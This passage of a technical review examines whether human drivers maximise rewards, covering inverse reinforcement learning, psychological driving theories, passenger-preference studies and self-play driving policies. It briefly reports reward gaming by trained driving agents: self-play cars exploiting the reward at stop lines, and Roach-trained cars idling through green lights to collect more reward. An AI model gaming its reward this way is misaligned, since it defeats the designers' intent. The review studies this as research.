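Konstantinidis and colleagues describe AIRL as reconstructing the reward that best explains how real drivers behave. Their $f$ depends on the action as well as the driver's observations, and they don't separate out the shaping terms, so the recovery theorem of Fu and colleagues doesn't cover it. With perfect training, $f$ would again be the logarithm of the human policy. Konstantinidis and colleagues need only the learned policy, and they report how it drives but not what the reward contains.

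The researchers want to predict how other drivers will respond to an automated car's plans. In one example, a car waiting to turn right at an all-way stop can go first or hold back, and they simulated both choices. When the car went first, an oncoming driver who wanted the same exit slowed down to let it through, and when it held back, the oncoming driver crossed first and a third car left sooner.

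At a collision rate of 0.65 per cent in ten seconds, a simulated car crashes about once in 26 minutes of driving. That may be acceptable for predicting the next few seconds at a junction, but not for controlling a real car, and Konstantinidis and colleagues don't propose using the policy for that. They point out that a model of other drivers has to reproduce tailgating and recklessness where people drive that way, while an automated car should put safety first. They leave the design of such a planner to later research.

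## Studies of what drivers regulate and what passengers want

Imitation can succeed whether or not drivers maximise anything, so finding out what they are trying to do requires a theory of what they hold steady and measurements that could contradict it. Psychologists have proposed several such theories since the 1970s.

### What drivers might hold steady

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that every driver has a target level of risk. Drivers speed up or follow more closely when they perceive less risk than their target, and slow down or leave more room when they perceive more. The target depends on expected gains and losses, so someone late for a flight accepts more risk than usual. Of the theories here, this one comes closest to a psychological reward.

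Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala, in Finland, thought that drivers usually feel no risk. On their account, people keep safety margins largely out of habit, and fear affects their driving only when a margin becomes too small. Until then, how they drive depends on other motives, such as hurry or enjoyment.

Ray Fuller argued that drivers regulate the difficulty of driving, which depends on how far their ability exceeds what the task requires. A tired driver has less ability to spare and may slow down in traffic that would normally be easy.

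The economist Herbert Simon introduced a more general idea, satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing driver has limits for speed and gap and doesn't adjust either one while it stays within its limits.

Suppose a driver in no hurry is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 m behind the car ahead. If the perceived risk is below the driver's target, Wilde's theory predicts that the driver will close up or take some other risk. Näätänen and Summala would expect no correction, because nothing feels dangerous. A satisficer would also make no correction if 60 m is within the acceptable limits. Fuller's prediction depends on whether the driver finds the task too easy.

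These differences are hard to see in recordings because risk, fear and difficulty all tend to rise as the gap shrinks, and a driver with better brakes might follow more closely under any of the theories. But the theories suggest differently shaped rewards. A target level of risk implies a reward that peaks at one gap, as the hand-written reward for the braking scene does. Satisficing implies a reward that is flat across a range of acceptable gaps and drops outside it.

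### Action points

In the action-point models mentioned earlier, a driver may also leave a gap uncorrected because the change is too small to see. A leader of width $w$ at a gap $s$ fills a visual angle of about $w/s$. If the follower is closing at a speed $\Delta v$, the angle grows at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx \frac{w\,\Delta v}{s^2}$$

The driver keeps the same acceleration until this rate crosses a threshold. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to perception research in the early 1960s. The traffic simulator VISSIM uses a later version by Rainer Wiedemann.

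Because the gap is squared, drivers should be much less sensitive to closing speed at long distances. With an illustrative threshold of 0.001 radians per second and a leader 1.8 m wide, the smallest closing speed a driver would notice is 0.2 m/s at a gap of 20 m, 1.4 m/s at 50 m and 5.6 m/s at 100 m.

Suppose such a driver is 50 m behind a leader travelling at a steady speed and is closing at 0.5 m/s. The image reaches the threshold rate at 30 m, since $1.8 \times 0.5/30^2 = 0.001$. The driver notices this after drifting for 40 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² for one second. The gap then opens at 0.5 m/s, and the driver does nothing until it reaches 50 m, where the leader seems too far away. Accelerating at 1 m/s² for one second restarts the cycle, which lasts 82 seconds and contains no randomness.

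A researcher who assumes the driver has one best gap would place it at the average, 40 m. The gap passes through 40 m twice in every cycle, and the driver doesn't touch a pedal either time. Fitting the earlier linear rule, $u = k_1 e + k_2 w$ (where $w$ is now the rate at which the gap opens), gives $k_1 \approx 0.007$ and $k_2 = 0$. The fitted rule explains about 7 per cent of the variance in acceleration, and the researcher would treat the other 93 per cent as noise.

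The inferred reward is also misleading. With these gains, the earlier formula for the weight on speed difference gives $q_2/r = k_2^2 - 2k_1 = -0.014$, so a driver who fails to see speed differences appears to like them.

Observing the same driver behind a wider vehicle could expose the mistake. Behind a lorry 2.5 m wide, the driver would notice the closing speed at 35 m instead of 30 m, whereas a driver with a fixed best gap would have no reason to change it. The test is imperfect because people may also leave more room behind a lorry to see past it.

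### What recordings show about thresholds

Real drivers correct themselves far more often than the driver in this example. Wagner and Lubashevsky analysed several hours of data from ten cars following one another round a test track in *Empirical basis for car-following theory development*. The drivers held their acceleration roughly constant, then changed it quickly, on average every 2.5 seconds. Individual drivers' averages ranged from 1.8 to 4 seconds, and didn't seem to depend on the gap or the speed difference between cars.

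The cars never settled at a preferred gap, although the IDM and most other models predict that they should. Moments with almost no acceleration and no speed difference lasted at most two readings, or about 0.2 seconds. The lead driver had been told to vary the speed, which must have made settling harder. But speed differences clustered tightly around zero while gaps varied widely, so these drivers controlled their relative speed more closely than their distance.

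On average, these drivers' accelerations were consistent with a linear rule like the one above, but individual accelerations varied widely around it. A researcher could recover sensible average gains from these drivers without describing what any driver did at a particular moment.

Wagner, Erdmann and Nippold (2020), in *Action-points in human driving and in SUMO*, tested the perceptual explanation with a larger dataset from German roads. They pooled about 1.4 million readings from 96 drivers and classed about 5 per cent of them as action points. If drivers act when they cross a threshold, the action points should cluster along a curve in a plot of gap against speed difference. Instead, their distribution largely matched that of all the readings, with slightly more action points at short gaps. In a simulation of Wiedemann's model, the action points did line up along the thresholds.

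Wagner and colleagues conclude that perception thresholds don't control human car-following, but they note that pooling the data could hide thresholds that differ from person to person. At a gap of 30 m, a driver with a threshold of 0.0005 radians per second would notice a closing speed of 0.25 m/s, while one with a threshold of 0.002 would need 1 m/s. Combining 96 such curves could blur the individual thresholds. They think this unlikely because their two distributions are so different, and because drivers who make a correction every few seconds rarely let a difference grow until it reaches a threshold.

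The results also depend on how events are detected. Wagner and colleagues found action points by simplifying each speed record into straight segments, and chose how much to simplify by trial and error. *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following* (2026) found in American motorway data that lowering the deceleration threshold for an event to 0.3 m/s² increased the number of events by 37.6 per cent, reduced the number of distinct groups from three to two, and changed which cue seemed to matter most. Results from a single setting are therefore weak evidence of what drivers respond to.

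The gap can vary a lot within a single drive. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) lists the shortest and longest distance to the leader in six sample periods:

| Duration | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4 s | 27.5 m | 34.4 m |
| 15.3 s | 11.1 m | 17.1 m |
| 36.4 s | 8.6 m | 25.0 m |
| 35.0 s | 9.7 m | 19.5 m |
| 37.1 s | 45.0 m | 52.2 m |
| 25.7 s | 64.0 m | 81.0 m |

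In the third period, the distance nearly tripled in just over half a minute. By comparison, the average time gaps of Zhu and colleagues' aggressive and conservative groups, in the same city, differed by only about a third. The driver may still have cared about the distance, because a preferred gap grows with speed and the leader's speed may have changed.

Models can produce this variation in more than one way. *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity* (2017) adds both random acceleration and action points to the IDM, because either could cause the speed oscillations seen in congested traffic. Instability in the driving rule itself could also cause them, and it is unclear how much each contributes in a given situation. The cause matters when inferring a reward because a band of indifference, unlike random acceleration, is evidence of what a driver tolerates.

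### Preferences together with beliefs

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats perception and preference as parts of one model. A person has beliefs about the current state of the world and how it will change, prefers some states to others, and acts to bring those states about while reducing uncertainty. Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, built a simulated driver on this principle. It chooses accelerations that keep a quantity called expected free energy low:

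$$\text{EFE} = E\left[\sum_s b(s)\log\frac{b(s)}{\tilde P(s)}\right] + E\left[\mathcal{H}(o)\right]$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability the driver assigns to each state after an action, and $\tilde P(s)$ is the probability the driver would like it to have. The first term increases as the two differ more. The second is the driver's uncertainty about the next observation, $o$.

Suppose a driver distinguishes three states, "too close", "comfortable" and "far", and prefers them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. If the driver coasts, the expected probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and the first term is 0.32. If the driver brakes gently, they are 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, and the term falls to 0.01. The probability of choosing an acceleration falls exponentially as its free energy rises. If only the next step counts and uncertainty is the same for both options, the driver therefore brakes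 58 per cent of the time.

This theory resembles reward maximization. If an action leads to a state $s$ with certainty, the first term is $-\log\tilde P(s)$, so the logarithm of the preferred probability works as a reward. The theory differs in how it treats uncertainty and in its use of the driver's own beliefs, which can be wrong.

Wei and colleagues trained the model on drone recordings of a 175 m stretch of Chinese highway. The recordings yielded 1,254 car-following segments, averaging 14 seconds each, of which 30 per cent were kept for testing. The model's inputs were the gap to the vehicle ahead, the speed difference and the relative rate at which that vehicle's image grew. They compared the model with the IDM and two neural networks trained by behaviour cloning, one with memory. The table ranks the models on unseen vehicles from the same lanes, with 1 the closest to human driving.

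| Model | Fitted numbers | Predicting the next acceleration | Driving behind the recorded leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 7,670 | 1 | 2 |
| Network with memory | 6,465 | 2 | 4 |
| Network without memory | 4,125 | 3 | 1 |
| IDM | 6 | 4 | 3 |

In the opposite lanes, where traffic was faster and lighter, the active-inference model still beat the IDM on both measures but predicted accelerations no better than the networks. The statistical tests compared 15 training runs of each model, so the differences probably don't come from random initialization, but the tests can't show whether the differences would hold on another road.

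The IDM never hit the recorded lead vehicle. The active-inference model hit it in the denser lanes in some training runs, and its collision rate varied a lot from run to run. Its psychological structure therefore didn't make it safer than the IDM, a formula with a handful of parameters.

The model's main attraction is that researchers can inspect its preferences. The most preferred state was a gap of 18 m with no speed difference. Wei and colleagues see this as agreeing with Fuller's theory, in which drivers want a manageable task that isn't getting harder. This is weak evidence for Fuller's theory, since the other theories would also predict that drivers dislike closing in on a car. The model also didn't include the driver's own speed, so 18 m is a single figure for all drivers on that road, whatever their speed.

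Wei and colleagues also say that the recordings can't separate preferences from beliefs. A driver who likes short gaps and a driver who expects the gap to grow soon can behave identically, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described in general terms. Wei and colleagues therefore favour beliefs that predict the recorded observations well, which assumes that drivers have a fairly accurate idea of what traffic will do. That assumption is reasonable on a familiar road, but it tends to make a driver's mistakes about traffic look like preferences.

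Separating a model's beliefs from its preferences helped explain crashes in one experiment. When a simulated driver hit the car ahead, the researchers traced the crash to its beliefs, because it had learned from crash-free recordings and couldn't recognise a car that close. They replaced its learned beliefs with simple physics and used its preferences as a reward for an ordinary planner. This eliminated all the crashes in those test scenes, but many more of the simulated drives strayed far from the human ones, so the preferences alone weren't enough to reproduce human driving. The new beliefs may not be the only reason the drives strayed, since the planner looked only 0.6 seconds ahead, compared with up to 3 seconds for the original model.

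Other researchers have since applied active inference to collision avoidance and conflicts over shared road space, and *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) adds emotion to such a model.

### Writing tolerance as a reward

A defender of rewards can answer that thresholds and satisficing are rewards of an unusual shape. For the driver who drifts between 30 and 50 m, one could write

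$$r = -w_g\,\max(0,\;30-s,\;s-50)^2 - c_p\,p - c_a\,l$$

where $p$ is 1 if the driver moves a pedal and 0 otherwise, and $l$ is 1 if the driver looks closely enough to detect a small speed difference. Every gap from 30 to 50 m is equally good, and both pedal work and attention have a cost.

The flat region alone doesn't produce drifting, because a driver with perfect perception would match the leader's speed once, anywhere in the band, and never need to move a pedal again. Drifting becomes worthwhile only if attention carries a penalty, and the penalty for watching closely for 82 seconds is larger than the penalty for the two corrections that the drifting driver makes in that time.

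This reply is mathematically correct and may even describe some drivers. But a reward with a plateau predicts less than one with a peak. Every gap in the band earns the same reward, so a researcher needs a separate theory of perception to predict where the car will be. The plateau also adds quantities that researchers can't tell apart using recordings. For example, a driver who brakes at 30 m may have just noticed the closing speed or may refuse to go any nearer.

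It also makes "maximise" mean less. A driver who takes the first acceptable gap, without comparing it with any other, maximises a reward of 1 for acceptable gaps and 0 for the rest. This is the descriptive claim again, and it doesn't settle whether drivers weigh one aim against another.

A car with radar does not need to save attention, so an engineer who keeps the attention penalty in the reward makes the car copy a human limitation for no benefit. If the engineer removes the penalty, the car stops driving like the human the reward came from.

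Experiments could make the reply more specific by paying drivers to keep a steady gap. The range of gaps they leave uncorrected should narrow if it came from indifference, but stay roughly the same if it was set by eyesight. If the range narrowed steadily as the payment rose, drivers would be trading effort against money, as we would expect if they had a psychological reward.

### Whether passengers want their own driving

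Even a perfect account of what someone wants when driving might not describe what they want as a passenger. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, the participants drove a 9.6-mile course. In the second, they rode through parts of it in automated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell participants that their own driving was included, and changed the scenery and smoothed out jitter so that nobody would recognise it.

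After each task, participants rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own. The researchers used measures such as distance to the car ahead and speed in turns to score how defensive each style was.

Participants generally preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 chose a style other than their own in at least one task. Preferences depended on the situation as well as the person. The preference for a more defensive style was clear in two of the four tasks, a lane change forced by a slow car and a left turn at traffic lights. In another lane-change task, participants on average preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

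Depending on the task, 80 to 93 per cent of participants preferred the style they thought closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. The correlation between participants' perceived and actual defensiveness was only 0.40. One participant, riding in a car that copied their own driving, said it left more room than they would have.

The study was small, and its statistical test counted several choices from each person, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the braking. Basu and colleagues offered only four styles, so they could learn at most which of those people liked best, not what they would have chosen freely.

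A larger survey had a similar result. Researchers at Florida Atlantic University asked 352 people about their own speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking, and then about how a self-driving car should do the same things (Galoustian, 2021, *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*). Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *What driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars*. However, the survey relied on people's descriptions of how they drive, and the participants in the simulator were bad at recognising their own driving.

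Several explanations fit these results. Passengers can't brake when they feel uneasy, so they may want larger margins than they need when they are in control. Drivers may also follow more closely than they would like, out of habit or misjudgement. Trust seems to matter too. Sajednia, Akash and colleagues note in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* that the preferred style depends on the situation and on how much the user trusts the car. If so, a reward inferred from someone's driving could describe the driver accurately and still produce an uncomfortable ride for the passenger.

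### Ratings of alternative trajectories

If people compare possible manoeuvres, nobody has to demonstrate the driving they want. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this approach at Waymo, an automated taxi company, in *WOD-E2E*. They selected 4,021 short scenes containing events that occur in less than 0.03 per cent of driving, such as a scooter falling into the road. For the moment when the car has to decide what to do, a program generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Trained raters picked three from a varied selection of these paths, including at least one good one, and scored each from 0 to 10.

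The raters used a written rule that starts each path with 10 points. A path loses 2 points if it is unsafe, 2 if it is illegal and 2 if the car reacts too late, and it loses 1 for unnecessary braking and 1 for inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when faults combine. Under the listed deductions, a path that is only unsafe scores 8, the same as a safe and legal path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. A crash would usually lose points for more than one fault. The weights are still set by hand, like those in the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited. The ratings therefore reflect both the raters' judgement of each scene and the judgement of whoever wrote the rule.

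Xu and colleagues don't report a rating for the recorded drive, so the ratings can't show whether it is always the best one. Some of the recordings also come from Waymo's automated system instead of a human driver. The paper does compare two scores for 19 systems that other teams submitted. The first is the average distance between a system's planned path and the recorded one. The second, the rating score, depends on how close the planned path comes to a highly rated path. The two scores agreed only loosely. One system was among the closest to the recordings but had a much lower rating score than most of the others, while another was further from the recordings than many but had one of the highest rating scores.

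So staying close to the recorded drive doesn't guarantee a good rating. This doesn't mean that raters disliked the recorded drives, because a path can stay close to a good recording on average and still go wrong at the crucial moment. The method may even favour the recording, because raters judged each path against the recorded movements of other road users, who had reacted to what the car actually did. If the car gave way to a van, a path on which the car goes first will seem to run into the van, although the van's driver might have waited.

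Newer systems show a similar, smaller divergence. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports an average rating of 7.96 for its own system on 438 rated scenes, against 7.91 for an earlier system that more often stayed within the accepted distance of a reference path. The gap totals about 22 points over all the scenes, so four scenes in which the newer system earned 10 and the earlier one earned 4, the lowest possible score, would be enough to produce it.

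We can also learn little about following distance from these scores, because they too have a flat region. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, a planned path receives a rated path's full rating if, after five seconds, it is within 7.2 m of that path along the road and within 1.8 m of it to the side. A car at 25 m/s travels 7.2 m in 0.29 seconds, so following at 1.3 seconds and at 1.5 seconds could earn the same score. A passenger might care about that difference, and the drivers behind almost certainly would.

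## Large systems that combine imitation with rewards

Raters can score a few thousand scenes, but not the millions or billions of steps over which a large driving system trains, so the feedback has to come from recordings, a written reward or both. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from Waymo, added a small safety reward to a very large set of recordings. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used no recordings. It trained a policy by self-play, in which the policy drives among copies of itself, in a simulator named GIGAFLOW. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) also used self-play but penalised the policy for straying from a model trained to imitate human drivers.

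| | Written reward | Human driving used in training | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Distance from other vehicles and from the road edge | Over 100,000 miles | 10-second scenes from San Francisco |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Destination, collisions, lane position, traffic rules, acceleration, jerk | None | Three public benchmarks |
| Cornelisse and Vinitsky | Destination only | 30 minutes | 10,000 nine-second scenes |

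### A safety reward on top of imitation

Lu and colleagues train a policy to maximise

$$E_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,E_{\text{human}}\left[\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary return. The second is behaviour cloning, and it rises as the policy gives more probability to what the human did. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts relative to reward. The cloning term covers only recorded situations, so the reward mostly determines what the policy learns to do in situations that nobody recorded.

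The reward has two parts. The first is $\min(d-1,\,0)$ per step, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle. The car therefore loses 0.6 points per step at 0.4 m and nothing beyond 1 m. The second is a similar term that starts 1 m inside the road edge and reaches −2 when the car is 1 m off the road. By these formulas, the car loses 1 point per step when it touches another vehicle, half of what it loses when it is 1 m off the road.

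The reward has no term for speed, progress or comfort. A car parked in an empty street would score zero, the highest score possible, so only the imitation term gives the car a reason to drive as people do. That includes keeping a normal following distance, because on a motorway the reward is zero until the bumpers are within a metre of each other. The discount factor of 0.92 also gives later penalties little weight. If the car makes 15 decisions a second, the rate of the recordings, a penalty two seconds away keeps about 8 per cent of its weight.

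Lu and colleagues trained on different subsets of the recordings, chosen with a classifier that predicts whether Waymo's own planner would crash or nearly crash in a scene. The table gives the results after training on the hardest tenth. A failure is any collision or departure from the road within ten seconds. MGAIL is a form of adversarial imitation.

| | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
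|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's headline result is that the combined policy failed 38 per cent less often than MGAIL in the hardest scenes. On the full range of scenes, MGAIL did slightly better. The combined policy also covered less ground than either imitator, so it may have been safer partly because it drove more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress made the car cover much more of the route with little loss of safety, but a large reward made the results worse.

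Lu and colleagues also sorted 80 failures, 40 from each of the two best methods. In 16 of MGAIL's failures the car clipped another object, and in 8 it left the road, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined policy. They suspect that an imitator trained without an explicit collision penalty doesn't learn to avoid small collisions when the driving is otherwise realistic. That agrees with the earlier finding that adversarial imitation weights a mistake by how often it happens, which is also why RAIL added hand-written penalties.

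Seven of the combined policy's 40 failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly, and MGAIL had none of these. The reward has no term for lanes, so the policy could learn to respect them only from imitation. In another 15 failures, compared with 6 for MGAIL, a replayed vehicle drove into the policy's car because that car was no longer where the recorded one had been, though a real driver might have braked.

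With this design, engineers don't have to know what human drivers want. They wrote a reward only for what almost everyone agrees on, that a car shouldn't hit things or leave the road, and the system learns the rest from the recordings. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have only rules of thumb for choosing $\lambda$.

### Driving learned without human data

GIGAFLOW reversed the balance between imitation and rewards. Simulated practice cost less than five dollars per million kilometres, and the largest training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Up to 150 road users share each simulated map, and one neural network with six million parameters controls them all, including the lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

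Each of them has a destination and a reward that adds up terms for reaching it, avoiding collisions, keeping to the centre and direction of the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and staying within limits on acceleration and jerk. The weights differ from one road user to the next. In symbols, road user $i$ receives

$$r_t^{(i)} = \sum_k c_k^{(i)} f_k(s_t,a_t)$$

where the $f_k$ are the shared terms and the program draws the weights $c_k^{(i)}$ at random. The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling, but not those of anybody else. A vehicle with a low weight on red lights learns to run them when it is in a hurry. The vehicles around it can't tell in advance that it will, so they have to learn to cope with the possibility.

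The resulting network can drive in a range of styles. An engineer can make it cautious or reckless by changing the reward weights, without retraining it. This makes mistakes in the weights much easier to correct than in the trial-and-error design that Booth and colleagues studied. Somebody still has to pick the weights before the car sets off, though, and recordings don't show which are right. The GIGAFLOW researchers made up their distribution of rewards, whereas Sun and colleagues had inferred one from human driving.

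Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe GIGAFLOW's reward as minimalistic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms and cite GIGAFLOW as an example of laborious reward engineering. The terms for lane position support the second view, since Knox and colleagues would class them as shaping. But those terms also introduce some human driving conventions, which other systems learn from recordings. The GIGAFLOW team used no human driving data, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that cars that practise only with each other have no reason to prefer one side of the road.

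Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks:

- CARLA, a simulator with scripted hazards along routes of 1 to 3 km;
- nuPlan, which reconstructs short scenes from recorded traffic;
- Waymax, which does the same with Waymo's recordings.

The policy collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers examined every case and blamed the policy for none of the nuPlan collisions and five of the Waymax ones. Most of the others involved simulated drivers that swerved into the car, or scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. An independent review of fault would be better, but the team published videos of the infractions, so others can check.

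In a long simulation, the policy drove over 3 million km between incidents on average. The paper compares this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and with 24,800 km per crash in a narrower study of San Francisco. The comparison favours the policy because, for this test, the researchers gave every vehicle weights that put safety first, reduced the random disturbances and let the cars make decisions more often. Every other driver was also a copy of the same careful network, an advantage human drivers don't have. The simulated cars averaged about 20 km/h, so the figure is weak evidence about motorway driving.

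On a Waymo challenge that compares simulated traffic with recordings, the policy scored 0.62 for realism, ahead of several models trained on human data. It therefore learned much of how people drive from the roads, the physics and the hand-written reward terms alone. This is some evidence that much ordinary driving is a sensible way to get somewhere without crashing, but weak evidence that people maximise these particular terms, because the policy covers a range of weights and nobody fitted any of them to a driver.

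*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) later built on the same ideas with less success. It trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to deploy one on real roads. The simulated cars turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions, but they also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play naturally produces the last fault because the other drivers always share the car's habits. The paper lists reward design among the main remaining challenges, along with scale and limited visibility.

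### Self-play tied to a human clone

Cornelisse and Vinitsky don't write a fuller reward because "it is not entirely clear what reward function corresponds to human driving". They also cite Knox and colleagues on the harm that reward shaping can do. Their hand-written reward is a single point for reaching the destination. A car that crashes or leaves the road disappears from the simulation and can't earn the point.

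Everything else has to come from people. The researchers first trained a cloned policy $\tau$ on 200 recorded scenes, which amount to half an hour of driving. Then they trained a new policy $\pi$ by self-play to maximise

$$E_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(o_t,a_t) - \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot|o_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o_t)\big)\right]$$

where $o_t$ is what the driver can observe. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the new policy would predict the clone's actions:

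$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\|\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the clone would brake gently with a probability of 0.6, coast with 0.3 and accelerate with 0.1, while the new policy has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The divergence is $0.6\ln 3 + 0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.50. With the weight the researchers favoured, $\lambda = 0.06$, that loses 0.03 points per step. At ten steps a second, and leaving discounting aside, the policy could differ this much from the clone for a little over three seconds before the penalty used up the value of arriving. (The training program balances the two aims in a slightly different form, so the real rate of exchange isn't exactly this.)

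When $\lambda$ is zero, the method is plain self-play. As $\lambda$ grows, the policy behaves more like the clone and picks up its mistakes. The clone drove badly, leaving the road in about 15 per cent of unseen scenes when it controlled every vehicle. Cornelisse and Vinitsky report that the new policy left the road more often as they raised $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.06, the policy's average distance from the recorded human positions was 59 per cent smaller than with plain self-play, and it reached its goal only about one percentage point less often.

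The divergence is also asymmetric. If the new policy gives 5 per cent of its probability to an action the clone would never take, the divergence rises by 0.05. If it cuts the probability of an action the clone takes 5 per cent of the time to one in 100,000, the divergence rises by about 0.38. The penalty therefore does more to keep human actions available than to prevent actions the clone would never take, and the policy still depends mostly on the reward to avoid disasters that no human demonstrated.

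Unlike Waymo's cloning term, this penalty applies in the situations the new policy itself reaches. It gives the car some human guidance in unfamiliar situations, but that guidance is only as good as the clone's prediction of what a human would do there.

The paper's abstract reports a goal rate of 93 per cent and a collision rate of 3 per cent, measured on the 200 training scenes with the policy controlling every vehicle. In the harder test, the policy controls one car among recorded human drivers, in scenes not used in training.

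| | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Plain self-play | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

Adding the penalty to self-play roughly halved its collisions. It still collided at least as often as the clone, though the clone reached its goal far less often. Some of these collisions would not happen on a road, because the recorded drivers can't react to the car being tested.

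### Thirty minutes of human driving

The 2024 experiment used a slow simulator and only 140 million training steps. Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the idea with 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Their reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They varied the amount of human data used to train the clone and tested the resulting policies in 10,000 unseen scenes.

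| | Human driving used | Collisions the car caused | Left the road | Completed the task safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART, an imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Half an hour of recordings cut the collisions the car caused by two-thirds, and another 29 hours brought no clear further reduction. The remaining collisions were also milder. In plain self-play, about 50 of 213 collisions involved a change of speed above 15 mph, which brings a substantial risk of serious injury, compared with about one of 62 in one of the versions with the penalty. But the car left the road more than twice as often, so the share of trips completed safely hardly changed.

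The most useful result for longitudinal driving is that the human penalty brought self-play's pace closer to the recorded human's. Plain self-play took roughly the right path at the wrong speed. On average, it was 13.3 m ahead of or behind the human along the road but only 2.4 m to the side, and it finished in 38 steps. With the human penalty, the error along the road fell to 5.6 m and the trip took 64 steps.

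The discount factor explains the fast driving, because it makes a goal worth less the later it is reached. With an illustrative factor of 0.99 per step, a goal reached after 38 steps is worth 0.68 points and one reached after 64 steps is worth 0.53, so the reward favours speed even though it has no speed term. Cornelisse and colleagues remark that people want to arrive on time, not as early as possible, and call this satisficing. The reward has no equivalent of the IDM's desired speed or time gap, and the policy in effect learned both from half an hour of human driving.

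These results, like the success of adversarial imitation, fit two readings. Drivers may have a reward with terms for pace and distance, with the clone standing in for the terms nobody wrote down. Or people may just have habits that suit other people's habits, with the clone copying them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky lean towards the first reading. They say that imitation has to complete the reward implicitly, but that it isn't clear whether the penalty can do so.

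It is also unclear from the tests how much realism is worth. On the Waymo challenge, plain self-play scored 0.680, and self-play with the penalty and 30 minutes of data scored 0.725. Using more data brought no improvement. The imitation model scored highest, at 0.755, but it caused more than twice as many collisions as the version with the penalty.

*SPACeR* (2025), from another group, describes the gap between self-play and human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. It rewards policies for human likeness, using a much larger model of human driving trained on large amounts of recorded traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues object that pedestrians and cyclists in *SPACeR*'s training followed recorded human paths, which makes it hard to tell how much the human model contributed.

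### Benchmark scores as rewards

If a benchmark already defines good driving, an engineer can train on something close to its score. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, did this because the usual sums of shaped terms stopped working when they scaled up training. Their reward for each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_{i,t}$ is 1 unless the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit, in which case it reduces the reward. A collision or running a red light ends the drive and subtracts $T = 1$. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't keep collecting reward without making progress.

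A popular older reward, from a system called Roach, had this problem. It rewards the car for matching a "desired" speed, which is zero at a red light. Some cars learned to wait through the green phase to collect more reward at the next red. Jaeger and colleagues observe that such rewards resemble imitation, because a hand-written planner computes the desired speed and position and the car earns points for copying it. The rule-based planner serves as the demonstrator, so the car also learns the planner's errors.

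They compared the two rewards at different mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded steps the program averages before each adjustment of the network. CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction.

| | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach reward | 34 | 2 |
| Simple reward | 21 | 38 |

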